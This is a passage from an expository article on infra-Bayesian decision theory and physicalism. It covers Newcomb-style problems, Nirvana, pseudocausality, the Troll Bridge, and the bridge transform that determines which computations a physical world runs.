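The total uncertainty about the policy is essential. If the agent were already certain that it would take one box, all the weight would be on (one box, full). Conjunction with taking both boxes would then leave only the zero contribution, whose expected loss is 0, so the agent would conclude that taking both boxes is perfect. Unlike conditional probability, conjunction gives a number here, but the number is useless unless the agent is uncertain about its own behaviour. In the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy gives this as one reason the theory can't use ordinary Bayesian hypotheses.

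### Nirvana

Gelb extends this solution to problems that repeat and have several steps. In Gelb's model, the state of the world includes the policy that the predictor expects. At the start of each episode, the agent is totally uncertain about this predicted policy, so the adversary gets to choose it. As long as the agent acts as predicted, the rules of the problem determine what it observes next. If it ever acts differently, the result is ⊥, a contradiction with a loss of 0. For Newcomb's problem, the losses are:

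| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | 0.001 | 0 (contradiction) |
| Agent takes both boxes | 0 (contradiction) | 0.999 |

The adversary picks the largest loss in each row, which is always the one for a correct prediction. The agent's worst-case loss is 0.001 if it takes one box and 0.999 if it takes both, so it takes one.

In 2020, Kosoy and Appel got the same effect by giving the agent an infinite reward, called *Nirvana*, whenever the predictor was wrong. An agent that plans for the worst case never counts on receiving this reward, so it behaves as though the predictor could not be wrong. Nirvana works only with worst-case planning. An agent that planned for the best case would need an infinite punishment for false predictions instead. Contributions make Nirvana unnecessary, because missing weight already has the lowest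 possible loss.

Gelb applies the same method to *counterfactual mugging*. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Causal and evidential reasoners who see heads refuse, because paying then gains them nothing. Let the loss be 0 for winning $10,000, 1 for losing $100 and 0.990 for breaking even. If the agent's policy is to pay, its expected loss is ½ when the predictor is right. If the predictor wrongly expects a refusal, heads leads to a contradiction, which counts as zero loss, and on tails the agent gets nothing, so the expected loss is 0.495. The worst case for paying is therefore ½. The worst case for refusing is a correct prediction, with a loss of 0.990, so the agent pays.

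In *XOR blackmail*, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the agent, writes a letter saying that either there are no termites and the agent will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. The blackmailer sends the letter only if it is true. An evidential reasoner pays because, once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there are no termites. But the agent's policy affects only when the letter arrives, not whether there are termites. An agent that pays gets the letter whenever there are no termites, so its expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. This is more than the $10,000 expected loss of an agent that refuses, which gets the letter only when there are termites. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses. A causal reasoner also refuses, but does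 worse than the infra-Bayesian agent in Newcomb's problem.

### Pseudocausality

This method can rule out a false prediction only if the agent does something that contradicts it, and in some problems the agent never has an opportunity to do so.

In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the million depends on what the agent would do on seeing it. One of the best policies is to leave the $1,000 if the million is there and to take both boxes if it isn't. Suppose the adversary chooses the false prediction that the agent would take both boxes in either case. The second box is then empty, so the agent takes both boxes. The prediction is wrong only about what the agent would do with a full box, which it never sees, so there is no contradiction. The agent gets $1,000, for a loss of 0.999. A policy of always taking both boxes has the same worst case, so the agent has no reason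 to prefer the better policy.

Gelb's condition for avoiding this failure is *pseudocausality*. Let π* be an optimal policy, and let C be the set of destinies in which every action is the one π* would take. The problem is pseudocausal if, for some choice of π*, every policy whose possible destinies all lie in C is also optimal. So a suboptimal policy must have some chance of reaching a situation where it acts differently from π*. Counterfactual mugging meets this condition, because an agent that refuses to pay sees heads half the time and then does what π* would not. The problem with two transparent boxes fails it, because an agent that always takes both boxes never sees a full box, the only situation where it would act differently from π*.

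Gelb states a theorem for repeated problems that are pseudocausal. As the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future, its lowest achievable worst-case loss approaches the lowest loss possible in the original problem. Policies that are optimal for the worst case in this limit are also optimal for the original problem. An ordinary reinforcement learner can learn to take one box if Newcomb's problem repeats, because it can try both options and compare the payoffs, but it has no guarantee of finding an optimal policy for other problems with predictors.

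A small amount of noise can restore the guarantee. Suppose the predictor fills the second box with probability ε even when it expects the agent to take both boxes. Each episode then gives an agent that would leave the $1,000 a chance to contradict the false prediction. After n episodes, the weight remaining on that prediction is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, this falls below 0.01 after about 460 episodes. The adversary eventually does better by letting the predictor be right most of the time, and the agent's average loss approaches 0.001. But if ε is one in a million, the same drop takes about 4.6 million episodes, and in a single episode the two policies still tie.

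Functional decision theory recommends the best policy in all these problems, including the noiseless one with transparent boxes. Gelb considers infra-Bayesian decision theory an approximation to functional decision theory, with the advantage of being defined precisely enough for a learning agent to run as code.

### Is worst-case choice too cautious?

An agent that plans for the worst case might seem too timid to do anything useful. For example, if its beliefs allow for a meteor coming through the ceiling at any moment, its worst case might always be death.

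The usual reply is that a disaster the agent can't influence doesn't affect its choice. Suppose an agent choosing between slot machines gives 95% to the hypothesis that the machines work normally and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything could happen, with a worst-case loss of 1. Its worst-case expected loss is 0.95 times its expected loss at the machines, plus 0.05. The 0.05 is the same for every machine, so the agent picks the machine it would pick if it were certain that they all worked normally.

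This reply doesn't work as well if the agent can still do something worthwhile before the disaster. Suppose gambling has a loss of 0.2 without a meteor and 1 with one, while saying goodbye to friends has a loss of 0.6 without a meteor and 0.9 with one. If the meteor has a probability of 5%, the expected losses are 0.24 and 0.615, and the agent gambles. But if a single credal set allows every probability of a meteor from 0 to 1, the worst-case losses are 1 and 0.9, and the agent says goodbye. Its behaviour depends on whether its designer expressed the doubt about meteors as a probability in the prior or as a wider credal set, and the decision rule doesn't determine which to use.

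A similar problem arises if the agent has slight evidence that the odd bits in Kosoy's example tend to be 1. If it is totally uncertain about them, it will never accept an even-money bet on a 1. It will accept if it narrows the probability of a 1 to between 0.52 and 0.6, but then it loses its guarantee if the true probability is outside that range.

Kosoy defends planning for the worst case because it provides the guarantee, which planning for the best case can't. The agent's prior can also include narrower sets than its most cautious hypothesis, and Kosoy told Filan that if the real world is inside one of them, the agent will learn this and exploit it. Regret bounds address how much the agent loses while learning.

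Another rule minimises the worst-case *regret*, the difference between the agent's loss and the loss of the best policy for the true distribution. Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung developed a version for weighted sets of distributions, which are much like sets of contributions. In the discussion of Gelb's post, one commenter objects that minimising worst-case regret works badly for learning. When actions change the state of the world, an agent facing an adversary would need an unmanageable amount of data to keep its regret low.

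### Counterfactuals and the Troll Bridge

Comparing policies requires *counterfactuals*, judgments about what would happen if the agent took an action it may not actually take. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Abram Demski argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional expectations, as in evidential decision theory. Otherwise, Demski argues, a bookmaker could offer the agent a series of bets that it would accept and be certain to lose money on. Kosoy holds a similar view, and points out in the discussion of Demski's essay that an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can also be a joint belief about actions and observations, in the style of evidential decision theory.

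However, Demski worries about a problem in which evidential reasoners behave foolishly. *Troll Bridge* credits the underlying results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and the agent's logic is inconsistent.

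Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes", and suppose the agent's logic proves X. The agent would then cross only if it had also proved that crossing leads to something good. If it crosses with both proofs, its logic is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. So the agent can prove that if X is provable, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, a sufficiently strong system of logic that proves "if X is provable, then X" also proves X. The agent therefore proves that crossing would destroy the bridge and doesn't cross, although the bridge would have been safe if its logic is consistent.

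Demski doubts that infra-Bayesianism provides any insight into this problem, because an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to assign probability 1 to everything it can prove, or probability 0 to contradictions. Kosoy asked for a specific scenario in which an agent would do badly for this reason. Demski didn't offer one, and thought it quite plausible that an infra-Bayesian agent would cope with the Troll Bridge by discarding the hypotheses that handle it badly. But Demski objected that this would solve the problem without explaining which reasoning is correct. Demski also wants a theory of rationality to represent the agent's logical reasoning, while Kosoy judges a theory by the guarantees it provides for the agent's behaviour.

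Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic (the logic of provability and necessity), but did not know what the result would be. In the physicalist framework, Kosoy and Appel still form counterfactuals by conjunction, but make the counterfactuals depend on which computations the world runs.

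## The bridge transform: which computations the world runs

An agent can be uncertain about a program's output in the same way that it can be uncertain about the colour of a ball in an urn. In 2015, Soares listed as an open question what it means for a physical world to run a given program. The bridge transform answers this question using the links between programs and physics in the agent's beliefs.

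### Computational universes and physical states

Kosoy and Appel give their agent a computer that can run any program from a finite set R. Kosoy told Filan that the starting point was an earlier idea called *Turing reinforcement learning*, in which an infra-Bayesian agent can experiment with such a computer. Each program outputs a symbol, such as 0 or 1, from a finite alphabet. A *computational universe* assigns an output to every program, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. For example, three programs that each output one bit give 2³ = 8 computational universes.

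Only one of these assignments is mathematically possible, but an agent that hasn't done the calculations can't tell which one. If it doesn't know whether some eleven-digit number is prime, it has to consider computational universes in which a primality test outputs 1 for that number and others in which it outputs 0.

Some programs never halt, so they have no output. Kosoy and Appel first thought they would have to represent this possibility separately, but Kosoy later realised that assigning these programs an output does no harm. No observation can confirm or refute the assigned output, so the agent remains uncertain about it.

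A *physical state* is one complete way the physical world could be, and Φ is the set of physical states. A state can cover all of space and time, so an element of Φ may be the entire history of a universe. All hypotheses share the same Γ, but each has its own Φ. One hypothesis might describe a marble moving between four positions, and another quantum fields.

A *physicalist hypothesis* Θ is an ultracontribution on Γ × Φ, the set of pairs (y, x) in which y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. It must contain at least one contribution whose weights sum to 1. The agent's own program appears in Γ as one program among others, and the physical states in Φ don't need to include a camera or a robot arm.

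### Entanglement

Suppose a calculator tests whether an eleven-digit number is prime and displays 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The agent doesn't know the test's output or the digit on the screen, but it knows they are the same. Its hypothesis is total uncertainty over two pairs, (0, screen shows 0) and (1, screen shows 1). Kosoy calls this kind of link between a computation and a physical fact *entanglement*, in a sense unrelated to quantum mechanics.

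If the calculator is broken and always displays 0, the hypothesis is total uncertainty over (0, screen shows 0) and (1, screen shows 0). The number and the screen are not entangled, so the agent learns nothing about the number by looking at the screen.

Filan asked whether the designer has to specify which physical situations correspond to which programs. Kosoy replied that the prior should include hypotheses with all sorts of entanglement, and some with none, and that the agent's evidence narrows them down. The prior should favour simple hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel didn't define such a prior in 2021, but Kosoy suggested adapting the Solomonoff prior by using programs that can consult an oracle, with the oracle's answers as the source of Knightian uncertainty.

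Some entanglement follows directly from the laws of physics. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, the history of the grid has to match the output of any program that correctly calculates that history. Other entanglement could take many bits to describe. The advantage over bridge rules therefore depends on whether simple laws can entangle physics with complicated programs without a separate clause for each program.

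### What it means to run a program

Informally, Kosoy says that the universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. The agent checks this by taking the conjunction of its hypothesis with each possible output. With the working calculator, conjunction with "the output is 0" leaves only a world whose screen shows 0, and "the output is 1" leaves only a world whose screen shows 1, so the world runs the primality test. With the broken calculator, the screen shows 0 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to conclude that the world runs the test.

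But the world may still run the computation, because a calculator with a broken screen can have working circuits whose voltages depend on whether the number is prime. The hypothesis about the broken calculator describes only the screen, so it doesn't rule this out.

On this account, the world can run a program without a processor that goes through it step by step. If a floor has seven rows of nine tiles, the number of tiles depends on the product 7 × 9. A hypothesis that includes this dependence implies that the world runs the multiplication, even if nobody counts the tiles.

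### Manifest facts

The bridge transform adds a third variable, α, to each pair of a computational universe and a physical state. This variable is the set of computational universes that the physical world does not rule out. Kosoy and Appel call the information in α the *manifest facts*. A program is *realised* if its output is the same in every computational universe in α.

Suppose there are two programs with one-bit outputs, and let 10 stand for the computational universe in which the first program outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Some possible values of α are:

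| Manifest facts α | What the physical world settles |
|---|---|
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | Nothing |
| {10, 11} | The first program outputs 1 |
| {10} | The first program outputs 1 and the second outputs 0 |
| {00, 11} | The two outputs are equal |
| {00, 01, 10} | At least one program outputs 0 |

When α is {00, 11}, neither program is realised, but the physical world still shows that their outputs are equal. This would happen if a lamp lit up exactly when the two outputs were equal and nothing else depended on either program. A program can also be partly realised. If its output is a digit from 0 to 9 and a lamp lights up exactly when the digit is even, a lit lamp narrows the output to five digits.

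α is a set of computational universes because a list of realised programs and their outputs couldn't represent these cases. For two programs that each output one bit, α has 15 possible non-empty values, only nine of which are equivalent to such a list.

### The definition

The bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is an ultracontribution on triples (y, α, x). Kosoy and Appel define it by a test that each of its members has to pass. A contribution θ on these triples belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if:

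1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y is in α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr_{Γ×Φ} [ χ_{y∈α} · (s × id × id)₊θ ] is a member of Θ.

Here the subscript + marks the pushforward, and id is the function that leaves a variable unchanged.

The first condition means that the true computational universe can't be one that the physical world has ruled out. For example, if the screen establishes that the output is 1, then the output must be 1 in the true computational universe.

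The formula in the second condition first applies the pushforward on the right. The function s rewrites the outputs of programs by replacing each computational universe y with s(y). Any weight that θ gave to (y, α, x) moves to (s(y), α, x).

The next step is to multiply by the factor χ_{y∈α}, which is 1 if the rewritten computational universe is in α and 0 if it isn't. This removes all the weight that s has moved outside α. As with conjunction, the remaining weights are not scaled back up.

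Finally, the projection pr_{Γ×Φ} drops α, leaving a contribution on pairs (y, x). Θ is a set of such contributions, so we can check whether it contains this one.

The test is meant to reject any α that is too large. If a physical state really leaves some other output open, the agent's original belief should allow that output together with the same physical state. The deletion limits the test to outputs that α leaves open, because a physical state that settles an output doesn't have to be compatible with any other output.

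For example, suppose the working calculator shows 1. The claim that this does not determine the output corresponds to a contribution with all its weight on (1, {0, 1}, screen shows 1). Let s be the function that sends both outputs to 0. It moves the weight to (0, {0, 1}, screen shows 1), and the deletion keeps this weight because 0 is in α = {0, 1}. The weight then projects to (0, screen shows 1), which Θ rules out, so the contribution fails the test.

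Suppose α is {1} instead. The same function moves the weight to (0, {1}, screen shows 1). The deletion removes this weight because 0 is not in α, leaving the zero contribution, which belongs to every ultracontribution. A function that leaves output 1 unchanged gives (1, screen shows 1), which Θ allows. The contribution therefore passes, and the program is realised with output 1.

When Θ is total uncertainty over a set of pairs, the bridge transform allows a triple (y, α, x) if y is in α and Θ allows x together with every computational universe in α. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2, and a warning light is always off if the output is 2 but may be on or off otherwise. Then α can be as large as {0, 1, 2} when the light is off, but no larger than {0, 1} when it is on, because the light can't be on if the output is 2.

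*Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* restates the second condition in terms of expected losses. For every function s and every loss function g(y, x) with values between 0 and 1,

θ( χ_{s(y)∈α} · g(s(y), x) ) ≤ Θ(g).

The left side is the expected loss after s has rewritten the outputs, counting only the cases that remain within α. So a rewriting that respects the manifest facts can never produce a higher expected loss than the agent's original worst case.

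Kosoy and Appel describe the intuition behind the definition as being able to change the computational universe freely, as long as the facts known to physics stay the same. They say this intuition did not originally lead them to the definition, which they justify mostly by its mathematical properties. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposed a replacement in 2025 that begins with the same test.

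### Dropping variables

The most basic of these properties is Proposition 2.1, which states that dropping α from the transformed belief gives back the original hypothesis:

pr_{Γ×Φ} Br(Θ) = Θ.

If the agent believes before the transform that the probability of a lamp being on is between 0.4 and 0.5, it believes the same afterward. Its beliefs about the outputs of programs, and about how those outputs relate to the lamp, don't change either. The transform only adds information about which computations the world runs.

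The bridge transform can't introduce any new beliefs about programs and physics. To see why, let s be the identity function, which leaves every computational universe unchanged. Because y is always in α, nothing gets deleted, and the second condition then requires the projection of every member of Br(Θ) to be in Θ.

The bridge transform also can't lose any contribution in Θ. For any such contribution, set α to {y} in every case, so that the physical world settles the output of every program. Any function s either leaves y unchanged or moves it outside α, where the deletion removes its weight. The result is never larger than the original contribution, so it also belongs to Θ. Every member of Θ is therefore the projection of some member of Br(Θ). The proof also shows that, because of downward closure, Br(Θ) always allows for every program being realised.

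An agent with several hypotheses needs a different projection, which drops the physical state x and keeps y and α. It can't average a belief about marbles with a belief about quantum fields, because they concern different sets Φ. After the transform, however, each hypothesis also includes a belief about pairs (y, α), which have the same meaning in all of them. If hypothesis Θᵢ has prior probability ζ(i), the combined belief is

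Σᵢ ζ(i) · pr_{(y,α)} Br(Θᵢ).

The order of these operations matters. If the agent drops the calculator's screen before applying the transform, it is left with total uncertainty about the output. The transform then allows α to be {0, 1}, as if there had never been a calculator. If the agent applies the transform first, α can only be {0} or {1}, even after it drops the screen. So although Φ doesn't appear in the final belief, the agent needs it to find out which programs are realised.

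### Partial dependence

A physical state can also depend on a program without revealing the program's output. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent is totally uncertain which. The output affects the probability that a lamp is on. Let ϕ(0) be the distribution over the lamp's states if the output is 0, and ϕ(1) the distribution if it is 1. The agent's hypothesis is the semidirect product ⊤_{0,1} ⋉ ϕ.

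The *total variation distance* d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The remainder, 1 − d, is their overlap, which one can calculate by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each state and adding these up. Proposition 2.6 states that the greatest probability of the program being unrealised is exactly 1 − d. Here are three examples:

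| Lamp off / on if the output is 0 | Lamp off / on if the output is 1 | Distance d | Greatest probability of "unrealised" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, the lamp copies the output, just as the working calculator's screen does, so the program is certainly realised. In the bottom row, the lamp doesn't depend on the output, so the program may be unrealised with probability 1. It may also be realised, since something the hypothesis doesn't describe could depend on the output.

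The greatest probability of the program being realised is 1 in all three rows. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains that one could always extend the model of the physical world to include something that runs the program, so it measures the greatest probability of "unrealised" instead. In the middle row, this is 0.7, so the agent can conclude that the world runs the program with a probability of at least 0.3. The greatest probabilities of "unrealised" and "realised" in that row add up to more than 1 because they come from different members of the belief.

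Proposition 2.5 shows where the 0.3 comes from. Suppose that with probability 1 − p, the lamp follows a fixed distribution regardless of the output, and with probability p, a distribution that depends on the output. The proposition states that d is the smallest p for which the lamp can be described this way.

In the middle row, a description with p = 0.3 has the lamp copy the output with probability 0.3. With probability 0.7, the lamp is off five times out of seven, whatever the output is. The total probability of "off" is therefore 0.7 × 5/7 + 0.3 = 0.8 if the output is 0, and 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5 if the output is 1. A smaller p is impossible, because changing the output has to change the probability of "off" by 0.3, and the output can affect the lamp only with probability p.

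A larger p is possible, because a machine could run the program every time and then use the output to choose between two biased coins, one for each column of the table. The lamp would behave the same way, so the agent can't distinguish this machine from one that runs the program only 30% of the time. The agent can therefore establish only a minimum probability that the program runs.

The proof of Proposition 2.6 uses the functions that send every output to the same value. Suppose a member of Br(Θ) gives the unrealised cases, those with α = {0, 1}, a weight of u(off) when the lamp is off and u(on) when it is on. If s sends every output to 0, all this weight moves to output 0 and none of it is deleted. The hypothesis allows at most 0.8 for (0, off) and 0.2 for (0, on), so u(off) is at most 0.8 and u(on) is at most 0.2. If s sends every output to 1, both limits are 0.5. Both sets of limits must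 hold, so u(off) is at most 0.5 and u(on) is at most 0.2, and the total weight on the unrealised cases is at most 0.7.

To show that 0.7 is achievable, the proof constructs a contribution with the following weights:

| Program's output | Manifest facts α | Lamp | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1} | off | 0.5 |
| 0 | {0, 1} | on | 0.2 |
| 0 | {0} | off | 0.3 |

There are four functions from {0, 1} to itself. All the weight is on output 0, so we only need to check where each function sends 0. For a function that sends 0 to 0, dropping α gives weights of 0.8 for "off" and 0.2 for "on", which match ϕ(0). For one that sends 0 to 1, the deletion removes the bottom row of the table and leaves weights of 0.5 and 0.2, which are within ϕ(1)'s limits of 0.5 each. The contribution therefore passes every test, and the program is unrealised with probability 0.7.

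### Why a single distribution is not enough

In the last three examples, the agent was totally uncertain about the program's output. Suppose instead that the agent has an ordinary Bayesian belief that gives each output probability one half, and that the lamp is always off. The lamp is unrelated to the program, so we would expect the transform to allow a probability of 1 that the program is unrealised, as in the bottom row of the earlier table.

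It doesn't. Let u be the weight that a member of Br(Θ) gives to the program being unrealised, and let r₀ and r₁ be the weights it gives to the program being realised with output 0 and with output 1. If s sends every output to 0, the weights u and r₀ end up on output 0, and r₁ gets deleted. The hypothesis allows a weight of at most ½ on output 0, so u + r₀ ≤ ½. If s sends every output to 1, the same reasoning gives u + r₁ ≤ ½. Adding these together gives

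2u + r₀ + r₁ ≤ 1.

If the member has full weight, then u + r₀ + r₁ = 1, so u must be 0. The program is therefore realised with certainty in every member of full weight, even though nothing in the physical description depends on the program.

Some members have u = ½, but their weights sum to only ½, and the missing half counts as a contradiction, which adds no loss. If the agent loses 1 whenever the program is unrealised, its worst-case expected loss is ½, compared with 1 under total uncertainty about the output.

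The same argument works for a single distribution over any number of programs. Each function that sends everything to one computational universe sets a limit for that universe, and these limits add up to 1. But the weight on each α counts towards the limit of every computational universe in α. A member of full weight can therefore put weight only on sets α that contain a single computational universe, which means every program is realised. This is why Kosoy says that for ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, the bridge transform implies that more or less all programs are always running.

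This is because a definite probability, even one half, is already a claim about the output. The physical world leaves the output open only if the agent can suppose either output without losing any weight, which requires total uncertainty. Certainty about an output is an even more extreme case. Kosoy says that the answer to whether the universe is running 2 + 2 is always yes.

Between these extremes, the answer depends on how uncertain the agent is. Suppose the lamp is still always off, but the agent gives output 1 a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The two limits become u + r₀ ≤ 0.8 and u + r₁ ≤ 0.6, so a member of full weight can have u as high as 0.4, which is the width of the range from 0.2 to 0.6. The width is 0 for a single probability and 1 for total uncertainty, which matches the earlier results.

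This creates a problem when the agent uses statistical knowledge about mathematics. About 4% of eleven-digit numbers are prime, so an agent might reasonably think the primality test outputs 1 with a probability between 0.03 and 0.05. But then, even with the broken calculator, every member of full weight assigns a probability of at least 0.98 to the program being realised. To find out which computations the world runs, the agent has to set aside much of what it could guess about the output.

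### Which rewritings to allow

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* questions another part of the definition, the requirement that the test hold for every function s from Γ to Γ. It calls this requirement concise but not yet fully principled. A computational universe consists of a separate output for each program, but an arbitrary function can ignore this structure. For example, it might change one program's output only when another program outputs 1.

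A narrower definition could allow only functions that rewrite each program's output independently of the others. This would reduce the number of functions from 4⁴ = 256 to 16 for two one-bit programs, and from 8⁸ (nearly 17 million) to 64 for three.

The doubt doesn't affect Propositions 2.1 and 2.6 or the failure of single distributions. Their proofs need only the identity function and the functions that send everything to one computational universe, and both kinds rewrite each program independently. The results about quantum mechanics rely mainly on being able to turn any computational universe into any other, which the narrower definition would also allow. The quantum paper suggests that these results might survive in some form under a modified definition but doesn't propose one.

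## What the bridge transform preserves and what it cannot say

Many definitions of "running a program" would give the right answer for a calculator. Kosoy and Appel chose theirs mostly for how it behaves when an agent learns something, describes the world in more detail or combines several hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* proves most of this behavior directly from the test that defines the transform.

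### Certainty in one direction

The bridge transform can establish that the world runs a program, but it can never rule this out. Even for the broken calculator that always shows 0, it leaves open the possibility that the primality test is running.

Proposition 2.4 states this in general. If a member of Br(Θ) gives weight to some α, moving that weight to a smaller set that still contains y always produces another member. A smaller α leaves fewer computational universes open, so the physical world determines more about the computations. Kosoy and Appel also call this property downward closure, but here it means shrinking the sets α, not reducing the weights. The property holds because the test deletes any weight that a function s has moved outside α. A smaller α means more deletion, so a contribution that passes with a large α still passes with a smaller one.

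Kosoy explained to Filan that any description of the world may be a coarse summary of a finer one. We can describe the world in terms of tennis balls, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields, and we have no guarantee that quantum fields are the last level. Programs could be running at some finer level that our description leaves out. An agent therefore can't know that a program isn't running. It can at most have Knightian uncertainty about whether the program is running, which restricts the preferences that an agent planning for the worst case can act on.

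### A limit on what stays open

α can always be smaller, but it can't be arbitrarily large. By Proposition 2.7, α can contain a computational universe only if Θ allows that universe together with the physical state. The test rejects any larger α for the same reason it rejected {0, 1} when the working calculator showed 1.

This suggests a simpler transform, which would take each physical state, list the computational universes that Θ allows with it, and use the list as α. By the second half of Proposition 2.7, the bridge transform is always at least as informative as this one. It is more informative for the lamp that is off with probability 0.8 if a program outputs 0 and 0.5 if it outputs 1. Either lamp state is possible with either output, so the simpler transform would always allow α to be {0, 1}, and the agent would learn nothing. The bridge transform also uses the probabilities, which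 show that the program runs with probability at least 0.3.

Proposition 2.7 also has the awkward consequence that if a hypothesis implies that some number is prime, so does every α it allows, even in a world with no calculators. That seems to make the manifest facts subjective, since the hypothesis is only an agent's belief. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent that has learned the hypothesis is itself part of the physical world, so the fact is now manifest in the agent's own state. They add that a second agent should agree if it knows that the first reasons correctly. They offer this only as a possibility, and would like to see theorems about when such agents must agree. Their reply also applies only to what an agent has learned, but a hypothesis in its prior may imply a fact that nobody has checked.

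### Applying the transform twice

Suppose that after the transform the agent forgets the calculator's screen, treats α as the physical state, and applies the transform again. By Proposition 2.8, the second set of manifest facts is the same as the first, apart from the smaller sets that downward closure always adds. With a working calculator, the first transform leaves the pairs (0, {0}) and (1, {1}), and the second gives {0} and {1} again.

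An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it changes nothing. Here, idempotence means that α already contains everything the physical state implied about computations, so a second transform would reveal no other running programs.

A commenter asked Kosoy why the theory needs physical states, since the agent drops them before it makes a decision. Kosoy replied that idempotence might make them unnecessary. One could start with a simplicity prior over beliefs about pairs (y, α) and allow only beliefs that the transform leaves unchanged. But the choice of prior matters, and Kosoy thought specifying the right one might still require physical states.

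### Learning more and looking closer

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether its calculator works or always shows 0. Its hypothesis is total uncertainty over three pairs: (0, screen shows 0), (1, screen shows 1) and (1, screen shows 0). If the screen shows 0, α may be {0, 1}. When the agent learns the calculator works, it drops the third pair, and α can only be {0} or {1}.

By Proposition 2.9, if Θ₁ is a subset of Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) is a subset of Br(Θ₂), because a narrower belief sets stricter limits in the test. So learning can rule out the possibility that a program is unrealised, but can never make it more probable. This is why, in the earlier example of a lamp that is always off, the greatest probability of "unrealised" fell as the agent's belief about the output narrowed.

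An agent can also refine a hypothesis by describing the same world in finer detail. One hypothesis might describe the calculator as a household object whose screen is stuck at 0, and another might describe it atom by atom. Both agree about the screen, but in the atomic description the currents in the circuits depend on whether the number is prime. As with the working calculator's screen, the agent loses this information if it forgets the atoms before the transform rather than after. By Proposition 2.10, transforming first is always at least as informative.

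This requirement explains why the transform can't rule out that a program runs. For any description of the world, there could be a finer one with a hidden record of every program's output. In the finer description, the support bound of Proposition 2.7 forces α to be {y}, so every program runs. By Proposition 2.10, that possibility must remain after the agent forgets the hidden record, so the coarse description must allow that every program runs, whatever else it contains.

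Extra detail doesn't always reveal extra computation. Suppose the agent adds the scratches on the calculator's case to its description, and its beliefs about them depend only on what the screen shows. Someone who knew what the screen showed could fill in the scratches at random without running another program. By Proposition 2.11, the agent's beliefs about programs and manifest facts don't change in such cases.

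### Combining hypotheses

Kosoy and Appel show with a small example that averaging two hypotheses can destroy information. Under the first hypothesis, a screen shows a program's output, 0 or 1. Under the second, it shows the opposite digit. The agent is totally uncertain about the output in both cases. Each hypothesis on its own implies that the world runs the program, because anyone who knew which hypothesis was true could work out the output from the screen.

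Now suppose the agent mixes them evenly into a single hypothesis:

| Program's output | Screen under the first hypothesis | Screen under the second | Screen under the even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1, with probability ½ each |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1, with probability ½ each |

The screen now looks like a fair coin toss whatever the program outputs. The mixture therefore allows the program to be unrealised with probability 1, although neither of the original hypotheses allowed this at all. Proposition 2.12 says that mixing can lose information about computations in this way but can't create any. For every p between 0 and 1,

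p·Br(Θ₁) + (1 − p)·Br(Θ₂) ⊆ Br(p·Θ₁ + (1 − p)·Θ₂).

The loss occurs because the two hypotheses have the same physical states. If each state also carried a label, "normal" or "reversed", the screen and the label together would determine the output. By Proposition 2.13, the two sides of this formula are equal when two hypotheses have no physical states in common. The proof splits any member of the right-hand side according to which hypothesis each state belongs to, and shows that each part passes its own test once rescaled.

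This justifies Definition 1.2, Kosoy and Appel's rule that the agent transforms each hypothesis separately, then averages the results under its prior. The agent would get the same answer by putting all the physical states into one set, with a separate region for each hypothesis, and applying the transform once.

The agent's conclusions depend on whether its designer puts a probability in the prior or inside a single hypothesis. The program is certainly realised if "normal" and "reversed" are two hypotheses in the prior, but it may not be if they are an even mixture inside one hypothesis. Using two hypotheses treats the difference between "normal" and "reversed" as a fact about the world, while using a mixture leaves that fact out of the physical description.

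### Using mathematical facts

An agent may prove something about its programs before or after it applies the transform. In the example of the lamp that lights up exactly when two one-bit programs have equal outputs, α can be {00, 11} when the lamp is on. If the agent then proves that the first program outputs 1, only 10 and 11 remain possible. Removing the other computational universes from α leaves {11}, and the second program is now realised as well.

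The agent could instead have conjoined its hypothesis with the proved fact before applying the transform. The lamp would then be on only with 11, so α would again be {11}. Proposition 2.14 shows that the two orders always agree, provided the agent also restricts each α to the universes that the fact allows. The same proposition shows that deleting the excluded universes from Γ does not change the result.

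Proposition 2.15 uses this to remove redundant programs. If one program always outputs the opposite of another, and the agent's hypothesis reflects this, the agent can omit the first program and compute its output at the end. Ten one-bit programs have 1,024 computational universes, and adding ten more makes 1,048,576. If the outputs of the new programs all follow from those of the old ones, the agent needs only the original 1,024.

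The line between mathematics and physics is also partly a matter of choice. In the lamp example, an agent interested only in the second program could ignore the first. The lamp would then reveal nothing about the second program's output, because it could be on or off with either output. Or the agent could treat the first program's output as a physical fact, like the state of the lamp, and the two together would determine the second program's output. Proposition 2.16 shows that treating some programs as physics is always at least as informative as ignoring them. Treating them as mathematics, and filling in their outputs at the end, is at least as informative as treating them as physics.

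### Small changes in belief

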